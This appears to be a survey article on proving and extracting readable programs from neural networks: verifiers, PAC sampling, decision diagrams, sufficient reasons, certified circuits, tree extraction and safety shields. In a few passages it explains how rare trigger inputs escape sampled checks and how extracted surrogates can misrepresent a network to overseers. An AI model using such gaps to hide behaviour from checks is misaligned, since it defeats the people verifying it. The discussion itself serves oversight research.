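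Binarized networks of realistic size also remain difficult. On traffic-sign classifiers with roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, the winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of 45 questions, but no tool proved any property.

A claim that no disagreement exists is also harder to trust than a counterexample, because verifiers have bugs, while anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the program and the network on it. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most images with counterexamples, so false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

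Rounding can also make a verifier's result wrong, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. Jia and Rinard cite work in which inputs fooled networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust. Binarized networks largely avoid this problem because the solver's formula contains only true/false values.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

Deciding whether any input in a given region leads a feed-forward ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete when the weights are rational and linear inequalities define both the region and the forbidden outputs. A proposed answer is easy to check, because only a linear problem remains once we know which units are active. But no known method finds an answer quickly in every case. Cheng and colleagues proved that the problem is also NP-complete for binarized networks.

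The competition benchmark SAT ReLU shows why the problem is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution must make all of them true. One ReLU unit can detect a violated clause. For the example above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. Further units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and the network's second output rules these out as solutions. The network has one hidden layer and outputs "yes" for every solution and no other input.

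The program "always answer no" disagrees with the network on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so checking even this short program is as hard as solving the puzzle. But NP-completeness only concerns the worst case, and four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

Checking for disagreement is harder with recurrent networks because they can read strings of any length. If their weights are fractions and their states can hold unlimited digits, they can simulate any computer program. Such a network could run a program a little further with each symbol it reads and accept the string if the program has halted by the end. An automaton that rejects everything agrees with this network on all strings exactly when the program never halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every such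 network and automaton whether they agree on all strings.

Real networks round their numbers, which removes this obstacle. A state of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ values, so the network is a finite automaton, and comparing it with another automaton is possible in principle. In practice, there are too many states to go through.

For transformers, the difficulty also depends on the length of the input. At a fixed length, attention can gather the values of a puzzle's variables from separate tokens into one position, where the MLP can test the clauses. Finding a disagreement is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzles, assuming the transformer has no normalisation layers, has enough precision and can be wider for larger puzzles. A transformer that computes with unlimited precision and feeds its own output back in for an unlimited number of steps can simulate any computer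 program, so the halting argument applies to it too.

### Sampling with a guarantee

When a proof is out of reach, the usual substitute is to draw inputs at random and compare the outputs. If the outputs never differ, the loop stops with a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"). It has two settings: e is the share of disagreements the investigator will tolerate, and d is the acceptable risk of ending up with a program that exceeds it. At the i-th check, the investigator draws

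n = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

inputs, rounded up. Angluin used this schedule in her 1987 work on learning automata.

If a program disagrees with the network on more than a share e of the distribution, each draw misses the disagreements with probability below 1 − e. All n draws miss them with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). With n set by the formula above, this bound is d/2ⁱ for the i-th check. The total risk of accepting such a program over all the checks is therefore at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + …, which never exceeds d. Without the term i ln 2, the bound would be d for every check, and the total risk could exceed d over a long run.

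With e = d = 0.01, the first check needs 530 inputs and the tenth needs 1,154. Ten full checks need about 8,400 in total. The formula does not include the network's size or the number of its inputs, so the method works with black-box access and on networks that no verifier can handle. A smaller e requires more inputs, and with e at one in a million, the first check needs 5.3 million.

The guarantee means that the loop has at most a 1% chance of stopping with a program that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of inputs. This holds only for fresh, independent draws from the chosen distribution. It covers average agreement, so the program may still disagree with the network on inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

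Under uniform sampling, the earlier program that is wrong on 100 of 1,048,576 inputs passes the first check about 95% of the time and the tenth about 90% of the time, which the guarantee allows. If those 100 inputs trigger dangerous behaviour, the investigator learns nothing about it when the program passes. An adversary who knows the trigger can use it every time, even if it rarely appears in the samples.

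An investigator who suspects that disagreements lie in a particular region can draw half the inputs from it. This makes disagreements there much easier to catch, but the guarantee then applies to the new mixture of inputs. Any distribution over strings of unlimited length must make very long strings rare, so some checks for recurrent networks use the hidden states to guide the search instead.

Guided search can also fail. The competition's SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard method, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation. A simple tool that relies on this method found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 by also splitting the problem into cases.

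## What has been proved about trained networks this way?

In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi used the whole loop to turn a tiny trained network, a binarized digit classifier, into a decision diagram and prove that the two agreed throughout a chosen region of inputs. A learning algorithm proposed diagrams, and a SAT solver either found an image in the region on which the diagram and network disagreed or proved that there was none.

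### Learning a diagram with a SAT solver

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. It tests true/false inputs in a fixed order and ends at an output of 0 or 1. An OBDD for the majority neuron works like this:

1. Test x₁, then x₂.
2. If they are equal, output their shared value.
3. If they differ, test x₃ and output its value.

Strings that begin with 10 and strings that begin with 01 lead to the same test of x₃, so the diagram has four test nodes, while a tree needs five. The difference grows quickly with the number of bits. To check whether at least 6 of 11 bits are 1, the diagram needs 36 nodes and a tree needs 923.

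The learner uses two kinds of query. A membership query gets the output for one input by running the network. An equivalence query is the same as the disagreement check, which the SAT solver performs.

Each node in the diagram represents a group of beginnings that lead to the same output whenever the same bits follow them. For the majority neuron, 10 and 01 share a node because x₃ decides the output after either. The beginnings 1 and 0 need separate nodes because adding 10 to them gives 110 and 010, and the neuron outputs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A counterexample shows that the current diagram has grouped two beginnings that behave differently. The learner finds them by a binary search along the string and splits the group.

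According to *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), this procedure takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log(m) membership queries to produce a final diagram with n nodes over m inputs. A diagram with 1,000 nodes over 64 inputs would therefore need 1,000 solver calls and about six million runs of the network.

The network had 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. Learning its diagram took 403 seconds for a region containing every image that differs from a given one in at most six pixels, about 83 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible images. Testing them all would have been faster, since such a small network can process 83 million images in seconds. But testing would produce only a list of answers, while the diagram is a program that can be used to answer many further questions with little computation.

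Counting the inputs that give output 1 is one example. In the majority diagram, one of the two ways to continue from the x₃ node gives output 1. Working backwards, three of the four continuations after x₁ = 1 give output 1, as does one of the four after x₁ = 0, for a total of four of the eight inputs. This takes one pass over the nodes, however many inputs there are. The same pass can compute probabilities. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the neuron outputs 1 with probability 0.972.

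Every image in a region around a clear image of a 3 should count as a 3, so the network makes an error on each image there that it labels as anything else. Dividing the number of errors by the number of images in the region gives the probability of error on a random image from it.

### Building diagrams without counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues dropped the loop. A binarized neuron performs a counting check, which can be represented by a small diagram. Their tool builds a diagram for each neuron directly from the weights and combines the diagrams layer by layer. Each step of this decompilation is exact, so the result is too. The tool took about three seconds on a 64-input network with twice as many hidden neurons as the one above, for images within the same distance.

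Networks of various sizes were trained to recognise the ten digits. The node counts include everything the tool held in memory. The results for regions around an image are averages over ten images.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Images covered | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 27% | all 69 billion | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | over 8 hours, stopped | – |
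| 64 | 10 | 49% | 83 million (up to 6 pixels changed) | 3 seconds | 592,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 1.3 billion (up to 6 pixels changed) | out of memory | – |
| 784 | 180 | 88% | 319 trillion (up to 6 pixels changed) | 4 minutes | 2.9 million |

The largest network in the table was easier to handle than the one with 100 inputs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the number of neurons per layer matters most, and the largest network has at most 50 in each. This case also shows where diagrams are useful, since running a network on 319 trillion images would be impractical. Covering a whole domain was much harder. The largest network for which the tool did so classified only 27% of the digits correctly, so it poorly represents the networks people use.

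The diagrams showed that when at most two pixels changed, the 784-input network made no errors around eight of the ten test images. The other two were images of a 1 and a 5, and the network misclassified these variants of the 1 only as 2s and those of the 5 only as 3s. An overseer who cares about one particular misclassification can use a result like this directly.

Exact counts can also be used to check statistical estimates. Zhang and colleagues compared their exact counts with estimates from a tool guaranteed to stay within a stated error range at least 80% of the time. The estimates fell within that range in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%, a shortfall that chance could explain. The exact method was 5 to 1,340 times as fast.

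### Does an exact diagram explain anything?

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) represented usefully accurate networks as compact diagrams that cover every possible input. The networks distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images. They also worked neuron by neuron, without a counterexample loop, and used sentential decision diagrams, a more compact generalisation of OBDDs.

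A network that separates 0s from 1s with 98.7% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two networks that separate 1s from 2s became diagrams with 1,298 and 203 nodes. The networks' design probably made them easier to compile, because each neuron in the first layer takes only nine pixels as input. A single neuron that takes all 256 pixels is harder to compile. With weights rounded to two digits, the neuron was still 98.6% accurate, but with five digits the compiler ran out of memory in all ten attempts. Because rounding changes the neuron, the diagram is exact only for the rounded version.

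Worst-case agreement is perfect here, and yet nobody can read 5,900 nodes from start to finish and come away knowing how the network tells a 0 from a 1. As a text, the diagram is hardly better than the weights. It is more useful as something to query, and Shi and colleagues got several short answers out of theirs:

- For one image of a 0, three white pixels settle the decision. As long as those three stay white, the network answers "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are.
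- Some pixels have no effect on any decision. One block of them feeds a filter whose output never changes the result.
- Most pixels push the decision in only one direction. For example, switching a given pixel on might turn some 0s into 1s but never a 1 into a 0.

Shi and colleagues used the first answer to draw an image that looks like a 1 to a person but contains the three white pixels, so the network calls it a 0. They conclude that the network relies on whichever pixels best separate the two digits in the training images, and has no concept of either digit. This is a kind of explanation, and they got it by querying an exact diagram without having to read it. However, the investigator has to think of the right question.

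These answers also depend on the choice of inputs. The two networks that separate 1s from 2s have similar accuracies, 98.2% and 96.9%. Over all 2²⁵⁶ images, the average number of pixels that must change to flip the decision is 11.8 for the first network and 3.6 for the second. On test images, the averages are 4.5 and 2.6. Nearly all 2²⁵⁶ images look like random noise, so the first comparison mostly concerns images that no one will feed to the networks. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, think the average over all images has little practical value and use samples instead. Their method gives smaller diagrams, but it builds each neuron's diagram from a list of all the neuron's possible inputs, so it suits neurons with few possible inputs.

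### Sufficient reasons for single decisions

The three white pixels are an example of a sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation. It is a set S of input features that forces the network's output on one input x. With those features held at their values in x, nothing that happens to the others within the domain D can change the decision:

for every x′ in D, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then N(x′) = N(x).

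The set of all features is always a reason, so people look for smaller ones. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a reason minimal if no feature can be dropped from it and minimum if no smaller reason exists. A minimal reason can be larger than the minimum. For the formula "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" and the input 111, fixing x₂ and x₃ is a minimal reason, but fixing x₁ alone is the minimum.

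A sufficient reason is also a one-line program, such as "if x₁ and x₂ are 1, output 1". It is exact on the inputs it covers and gives no output on the rest. Collecting reasons until they cover every input would produce a complete program, but it might be unreadable. For the vote among 11 bits, the program would be the same list of 462 sets.

Researchers can find a minimum reason with a counterexample loop. Every counterexample differs from x in some features, and any sufficient reason must fix at least one of them, since otherwise it would allow the counterexample. The loop collects these sets of differing features. In each round, one solver computes the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every collected set (a minimum hitting set), and another searches for a new counterexample.

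Take the majority neuron and the input 110, on which it outputs 1:

| Features fixed | Counterexample | What a reason must therefore fix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | x₁ or x₂ |
| x₁ | 100 | x₂ |
| x₂ | 010 | x₁ |
| x₁ and x₂ | none | |

With x₁ and x₂ fixed, only 110 and 111 remain, and the neuron outputs 1 on both. No smaller reason exists, because the loop always proposes the smallest set consistent with the counterexamples so far. So x₃ did not affect this decision, although it can determine others.

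A simpler method starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, using a verifier to check for a counterexample after each step. The result is a minimal reason, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, though a smaller reason may exist. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that the number of verifier queries grows linearly with the number of features, and that each query is NP-complete. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so a single explanation can take thousands of these queries.

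Testing all the features at once does not work, because features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. On input 111, the majority neuron's output stays the same if any one bit is freed, but can change if any two are. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up how much each freed pixel could reduce the correct class's lead. Suppose bounds on the network show that the correct class leads its rival by 5 points and that freeing each of three pixels could reduce the lead by at most 1, 2 and 4 points respectively. Freeing the first two together is safe, because that reduces the lead by at most 3. Freeing all three might reduce it by 7, so the method doesn't allow it. The resulting reason is always valid, but it may include unnecessary pixels because the bounds are loose. A second stage uses attacks on the network, and an exact solver if necessary, to measure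 how many pixels are unnecessary.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a simplified one that outputs a range of values guaranteed to contain the true output, so any reason that is sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original. Boumazouza and colleagues note that earlier work computed reasons on surrogate models without such a guarantee, so those reasons may not hold for the network itself. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead saves time by reusing the case splits from earlier verifier questions.

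The networks are still small. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a standard design for image classifiers, on the 3,072-value images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods become intractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes two of the networks from *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Based on their layer sizes, the traffic-sign classifier has about 273,000 parameters, and the network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft has about 117,000.

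At this scale, the domain D usually contains only small changes to one image, which weakens the explanation. Fixing the three white pixels guaranteed the classification under any change to the other 253, whereas a reason computed over a small neighbourhood guarantees it only when the remaining pixels each change slightly. If the network is robust throughout the neighbourhood, the minimum reason is the empty set, which doesn't identify the pixels that made the image a 7.

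### Proving which parts of a network matter

Hadad and colleagues applied the same ideas to the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or filters, that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means overwriting the activations of all the other components with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and checking whether the output changes. A circuit narrows down which neurons a surrogate program has to account for, but it is not a surrogate program itself, because someone still has to work out what its neurons compute.

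Researchers normally test circuits on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove claims about every input in a region. They ran the disagreement check with a circuit in the program's place, allowing the two outputs to differ by a set tolerance. They certified two kinds of agreement:

- Input robustness: with the other components set to zero, the circuit stays close to the network on all inputs near the chosen images.
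- Patching robustness: the circuit stays close to the network on the chosen images when the other components take any values that nearby inputs can produce in them.

A greedy search started from the full network and removed components one by one as long as a check still passed. The standard version checked only a batch of three images, while the certified version required the verifier to prove agreement around all three. The table gives the averages for input robustness over at least 100 batches per network. A sampled circuit "held" if the verifier confirmed that it was robust too.

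| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that held | Size of certified circuits | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

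All the certified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the search kept only circuits that passed the same test. Between 53% and 90% of the sampled circuits failed on inputs near the images used to find them, and avoiding these failures took only one to three more components on average. When tested for patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages held.

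The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling. The sampled search tested only the three images, so the results don't show how circuits would fare if it had also tested random or hostile inputs nearby. The failure rate also depends on what counts as agreement. On the digit network, the main test allowed the correct class's score to differ by up to 2, and 19% of sampled circuits passed. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% passed.

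Certified circuits can also include so much of the network that they explain little. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 kept about 66 of the 72 filters. On the digit network, widening the neighbourhood to five times its original radius increased the size of the certified circuits from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons. No circuit found by sampling held at that radius.

Small circuits are easier to study, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂. The first three components form a circuit that also outputs x₂. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. The second and fourth components form another correct circuit,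 and removing either or both breaks it. The smallest circuit is the first component alone. An investigator who found the second and fourth components would explain the network differently from one who found the first. A greedy search that starts with the full network and removes one component at a time can remove only the sixth, whatever order it uses, because removing any other changes the output. It therefore stops with five components, although one is enough.

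The hitting-set loop can sometimes find the smallest circuit. If removing some set of components breaks the full network's behaviour, every correct circuit must contain at least one of them. This reasoning requires that adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. The toy network violates this requirement because its first component is correct alone but wrong together with the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that the requirement holds when a circuit must be robust to inputs and patching at once, if the patching values come from a region at least as wide as the inputs and can mix freely.

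They ran this search only on the digit network, for one image at a time. Each image took thousands of verifier queries, even when they considered removing at most three neurons together. The result is a lower bound on the size of any correct circuit. In some runs the greedy search had already reached this bound, which proves that those circuits were as small as possible. In one run the procedure returned a circuit with no components, because the test passed even with every neuron removed.

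## How are decision trees and control programs extracted?

Exact diagrams and certified circuits are available only for networks that a compiler or solver can analyse. The methods below for extracting decision trees need only the network's outputs, so they work on networks of any size, but most of them never search for an input on which the tree and the network disagree.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

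TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik tested on voting records and DNA in the 1990s, grows its tree from the top down. Ordinary tree learners divide a fixed set of examples at every node, so they have few left when they choose the lower splits. TREPAN never runs short, because the network can label any input. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose the leaf with the most to gain. A leaf's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
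2. Generate random inputs that pass every test on the way to that leaf and label them with the network, until the leaf has at least 1,000 examples.
3. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the network's answers.
4. Leave a new leaf unsplit if the network almost certainly gives at least 95% of the inputs there the same label.

For example, a leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with disagreement on 5% of them, scores 0.02. A leaf that 10% reach, with disagreement on 30%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits it first.

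A test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so a single test can express the majority neuron's vote.

TREPAN concentrates on the parts of the tree that often disagree with the network, but it has no counterexample loop. It draws inputs at random instead of searching for one on which the tree and the network disagree. It also draws each feature separately, which ignores correlations between features. In a lending task, this could produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the tree might then use some of its few tests on applicants who can't exist.

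The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The last column below follows from the reported accuracies if we treat each task as a yes/no question.

| Task | Agreement with the network | Average number of tests in the tree | Share of the network's mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
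| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

The results for heart disease and protein-coding DNA differ by less than two points in agreement but by 32 points in the share of mistakes reproduced. The protein-coding network was right 94.1% of the time, so its mistakes had little effect on overall agreement.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved how inputs are generated. They fitted a set of bell-shaped clusters to the training data, which preserves some of the relations between features, and sampled directly from the part of each cluster that reaches a given leaf. An earlier method sampled from the whole distribution and discarded inputs that did not reach the leaf. If one input in 10,000 reaches it, collecting 1,000 examples that way takes about ten million draws.

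They compared their trees with those from CART, a standard tree learner, by scoring each tree's agreement with the network from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms. Their trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer data, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin diseases and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. The gains are modest and the datasets are small, with only 97 patients in the prostate data.

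Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited data. This makes the result repeatable, but the tree may still match the network badly. In practice, repeated extractions from the same model also gave partly different trees. When they extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk (a random forest, not a network), two trees shared on average 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% with 20,000.

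### Controllers and the states they visit

A controller's output affects its next input, which makes extraction harder. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so recordings of it contain few states in which the pole leans far. A tree trained on these recordings will eventually make a small mistake that causes the pole to lean, and it will have had few examples of how to recover.

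VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
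4. Give each state a weight: the total reward expected if the network stays in control, minus the reward expected if it first takes the worst available action.
5. Draw a new training set in proportion to the weights and fit a new tree to it with CART.

VIPER weights each state by how much the worst action would reduce the expected reward. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 200 in two states, and the worst action would reduce this to 10 in one and to 199 in the other. The weights are 190 and 1, so the first state appears 190 times as often in the new training set. If a network outputs only the probability of each action, with no estimate of future reward, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. A state then gets a high weight if the network almost never takes one of the actions there. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation.

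VIPER resembles the counterexample loop in that any visited state where the tree and the network choose different actions serves as a counterexample, and the next tree trains on it with the network's action. But VIPER finds only the disagreements that the tree runs into during its own play, rather than searching for them. CART also allows errors on its training data, so a new tree can repeat a mistake already in the data. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (80 for the Atari game Pong), even if disagreements remain.

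VIPER also aims for high reward rather than agreement with the network. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that is essentially a corridor, with a prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A program that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, so it wins nothing. A program that always walks right wins nearly as much as the network, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere. Someone who needs a working controller should prefer the second program, but the first is a much better account of the network, even though it omits the most important step, going through the door.

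| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 (the maximum) |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 (the maximum) |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 (the maximum) |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Without the weights, the same kind of loop needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong. These controllers perform well, but the results do not show how often each tree chooses the same action as its network. The cart-pole tree consists of one test and two actions, and many different controllers could earn a perfect score on such an easy task. In Atari Pong, the network receives the screen image and the tree receives seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree can't show how the network gets from pixels to those quantities. A tree with 769 nodes may also be too large for anyone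 to read.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues extracted these trees mainly because solvers can handle them easily. In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same claim applies again after each return, so the tree never loses. The tree and the ball's motion are piecewise linear, so the SMT solver Z3 can check the claim for every starting position and speed in the stated range.

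The first attempt failed because Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. The team fixed this in two separate ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region and by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

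The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the tree and the network must have chosen different actions at some point. The solver had therefore exposed a disagreement between them while checking something else. Neither repair used the network's output. Lengthening the paddle left the tree unchanged, so it still disagreed with the network, but the proof succeeded. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network loses from some other position.

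On cart-pole, the team used Z3 to prove that the three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. They also tried to prove a stronger property, that the system always settles back to its resting position, but found that neither the tree nor the network had it. They got a stable tree only when they used a classical controller as the teacher instead of the network.

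### Building a control program and its safety proof together

VIPER uses the solver after extraction, and people make the repairs. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) puts the proof inside a CEGIS loop. In one example, a motor must keep a pendulum upright. The network takes in the angle η and the angular speed ω and outputs a force. The program language is the set of formulas θ₁η + θ₂ω, and the synthesiser has to find θ₁ and θ₂.

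The search starts with both coefficients at zero, makes small random changes to them, and moves them in the direction that improves a score. The score rises as the program's force gets closer to the network's in the states the program visits, and falls sharply if the program enters an unsafe state. In one run, the result was "return −12.05η − 5.87ω", which means the motor pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans (η) and the faster it is falling (ω).

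To prove that such a program is safe, the method looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave. It describes the set with a polynomial E that must meet three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

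Suppose a system halves x at every step, starts with x between −1 and 1, and is unsafe when x is beyond 4 in either direction. Then E = x² − 4 works because it is at most −3 at the start, never increases, and is more than 12 in any unsafe state. The system therefore never becomes unsafe.

One simple formula may not be safe from every starting state, so the loop can assemble several:

1. An SMT solver looks for a starting state that no proof covers yet. If there is none, the program is complete.
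2. The synthesiser fits a formula to the network, and the verifier looks for an invariant.
3. If the verifier fails, the loop halves the region around that starting state and tries again.
4. If the verifier succeeds, the formula becomes a new branch of the program, which applies wherever its invariant holds.

For an oscillator with state (x, y), the first formula was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the loop added a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, and together the two invariants covered every starting state. A "counterexample" here is a starting state where the program has not been proved safe. The program might still be safe there, because the verifier can fail to find an invariant that exists. Zhu and colleagues note that the loop may never end, because the regions can keep shrinking indefinitely.

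### Using the program as a shield

The finished program can protect the running network. At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is outside the invariant, the monitor replaces the network's action with the program's. This keeps the system inside the invariant, provided the model of the physics is right.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. Most of the networks had hidden layers of 240 and 200 units. In seven tasks the network never became unsafe. The table shows six of the other eight.

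| Task | State variables | Branches in the program | Time to build it | Failures without the shield | Shield interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 1 minute | 182 | 185 | 6% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 18 minutes | 60 | 65 | 10% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 17 minutes | 47 | 1,799 | 6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 3 minutes | 61 | 236 | 5% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 1 | 20 minutes | 40 | 1,080 | 6% |
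| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 10 minutes | 371 | 93,703 | 21% |

The shield prevented every failure. It slowed the system by 2% to 10% in 14 of the tasks, and by 21% in the last. Even in that task, it replaced fewer than 2% of the network's five million actions.

The program can behave very differently from the network even when the shield rarely intervenes. The shield steps in only when the network is about to leave the invariant, and inside the invariant the two can differ freely. In a data-centre cooling task, the shield never intervened, and the network brought the system to a steady state in 14.6 steps on average, while the program running alone took 40.1.

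### Counterexamples to safety and counterexamples to agreement

A trained network guides the CEGIS loop that builds these programs, but the loop removes counterexamples to safety. To explain the network, it would have to remove states where the program and the network act differently. Suppose the program pushes the pendulum with a force of 6 where the network pushes with a force of 3, and the pendulum stays up either way. A disagreement check would return this state and force a correction, but a safety check would not, so the difference remains in the finished program.

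If the program and the network take the same action in some state and the pendulum falls, the program is faithful to the network there. The safety check still rejects the program, and the repair makes it less faithful. A safety loop therefore removes the behaviour that an overseer would most want an explanation to reveal. The pendulum network failed 60 times in simulation, while its extracted program provably never fails. Anyone who read the program as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that the network never drops the pendulum.

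Zhu and colleagues state that a safety proof for the program does not carry over to the network. The proof covers the program running alone and the network running behind the shield. The shield is still valuable to an overseer because it makes a network safer to use without anyone having to understand it, and for a controller that may be more useful than an explanation. When the team made the pendulum heavier, they built a new shield in under ten minutes without retraining the network. This also shows that the program does not explain the network, because the program had to change even though the network stayed the same.

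### From explaining the network to replacing it

Much of the later work on controllers moves further from explanation, because its goal is a readable controller that performs well. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents, with one tree per agent and at most six tests on any path. They measured the trees by performance because "our goal is to deploy these policies, not the expert ones". While growing the trees, the method discards training states in which too few of the team's trees would match their networks. A counterexample loop would instead concentrate on those states.

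Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that imitation is the wrong approach when the tree must be small, because a small tree can't copy a complicated network and VIPER's trees use some of their few tests on states they never reach. They instead give a solver a complete model of the environment, and it finds the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. With seven tests, these trees came close to the best possible controller in 8 of 13 small environments. The argument is convincing when the goal is to build a controller. But someone trying to understand a network may care most about its behaviour in rarely visited states, and a tree built without the network gives no information about that behaviour.

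*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, PROPEL, which alternates between improving a network and converting it into a program, so the network keeps changing during extraction. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses a transformer to write game-playing programs directly from the game's rewards, with no existing network to explain. It contrasts this approach with fitting a surrogate to an existing model.

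### Choosing between size and agreement

For classifiers, some researchers have kept agreement with the model as the goal and used solvers to find the best small program. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out that there is usually no single best program, because larger programs can match the model more closely. They therefore compute all the Pareto-optimal programs, which are those that no other program improves on in size or agreement without being worse in the other.

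The user supplies a list of possible tests, a preference for some tests over others and a limit on size. The method labels a random sample of inputs with the model, then uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of required conditions while maximizing a score for satisfying optional ones. The program is required to be a valid decision diagram, and its score increases with each sampled input it labels as the model does, each node it leaves unused and each preferred test it uses. After finding one optimal diagram, the method searches for more accurate ones that are harder to read and less accurate ones that are easier to read, until none are left.

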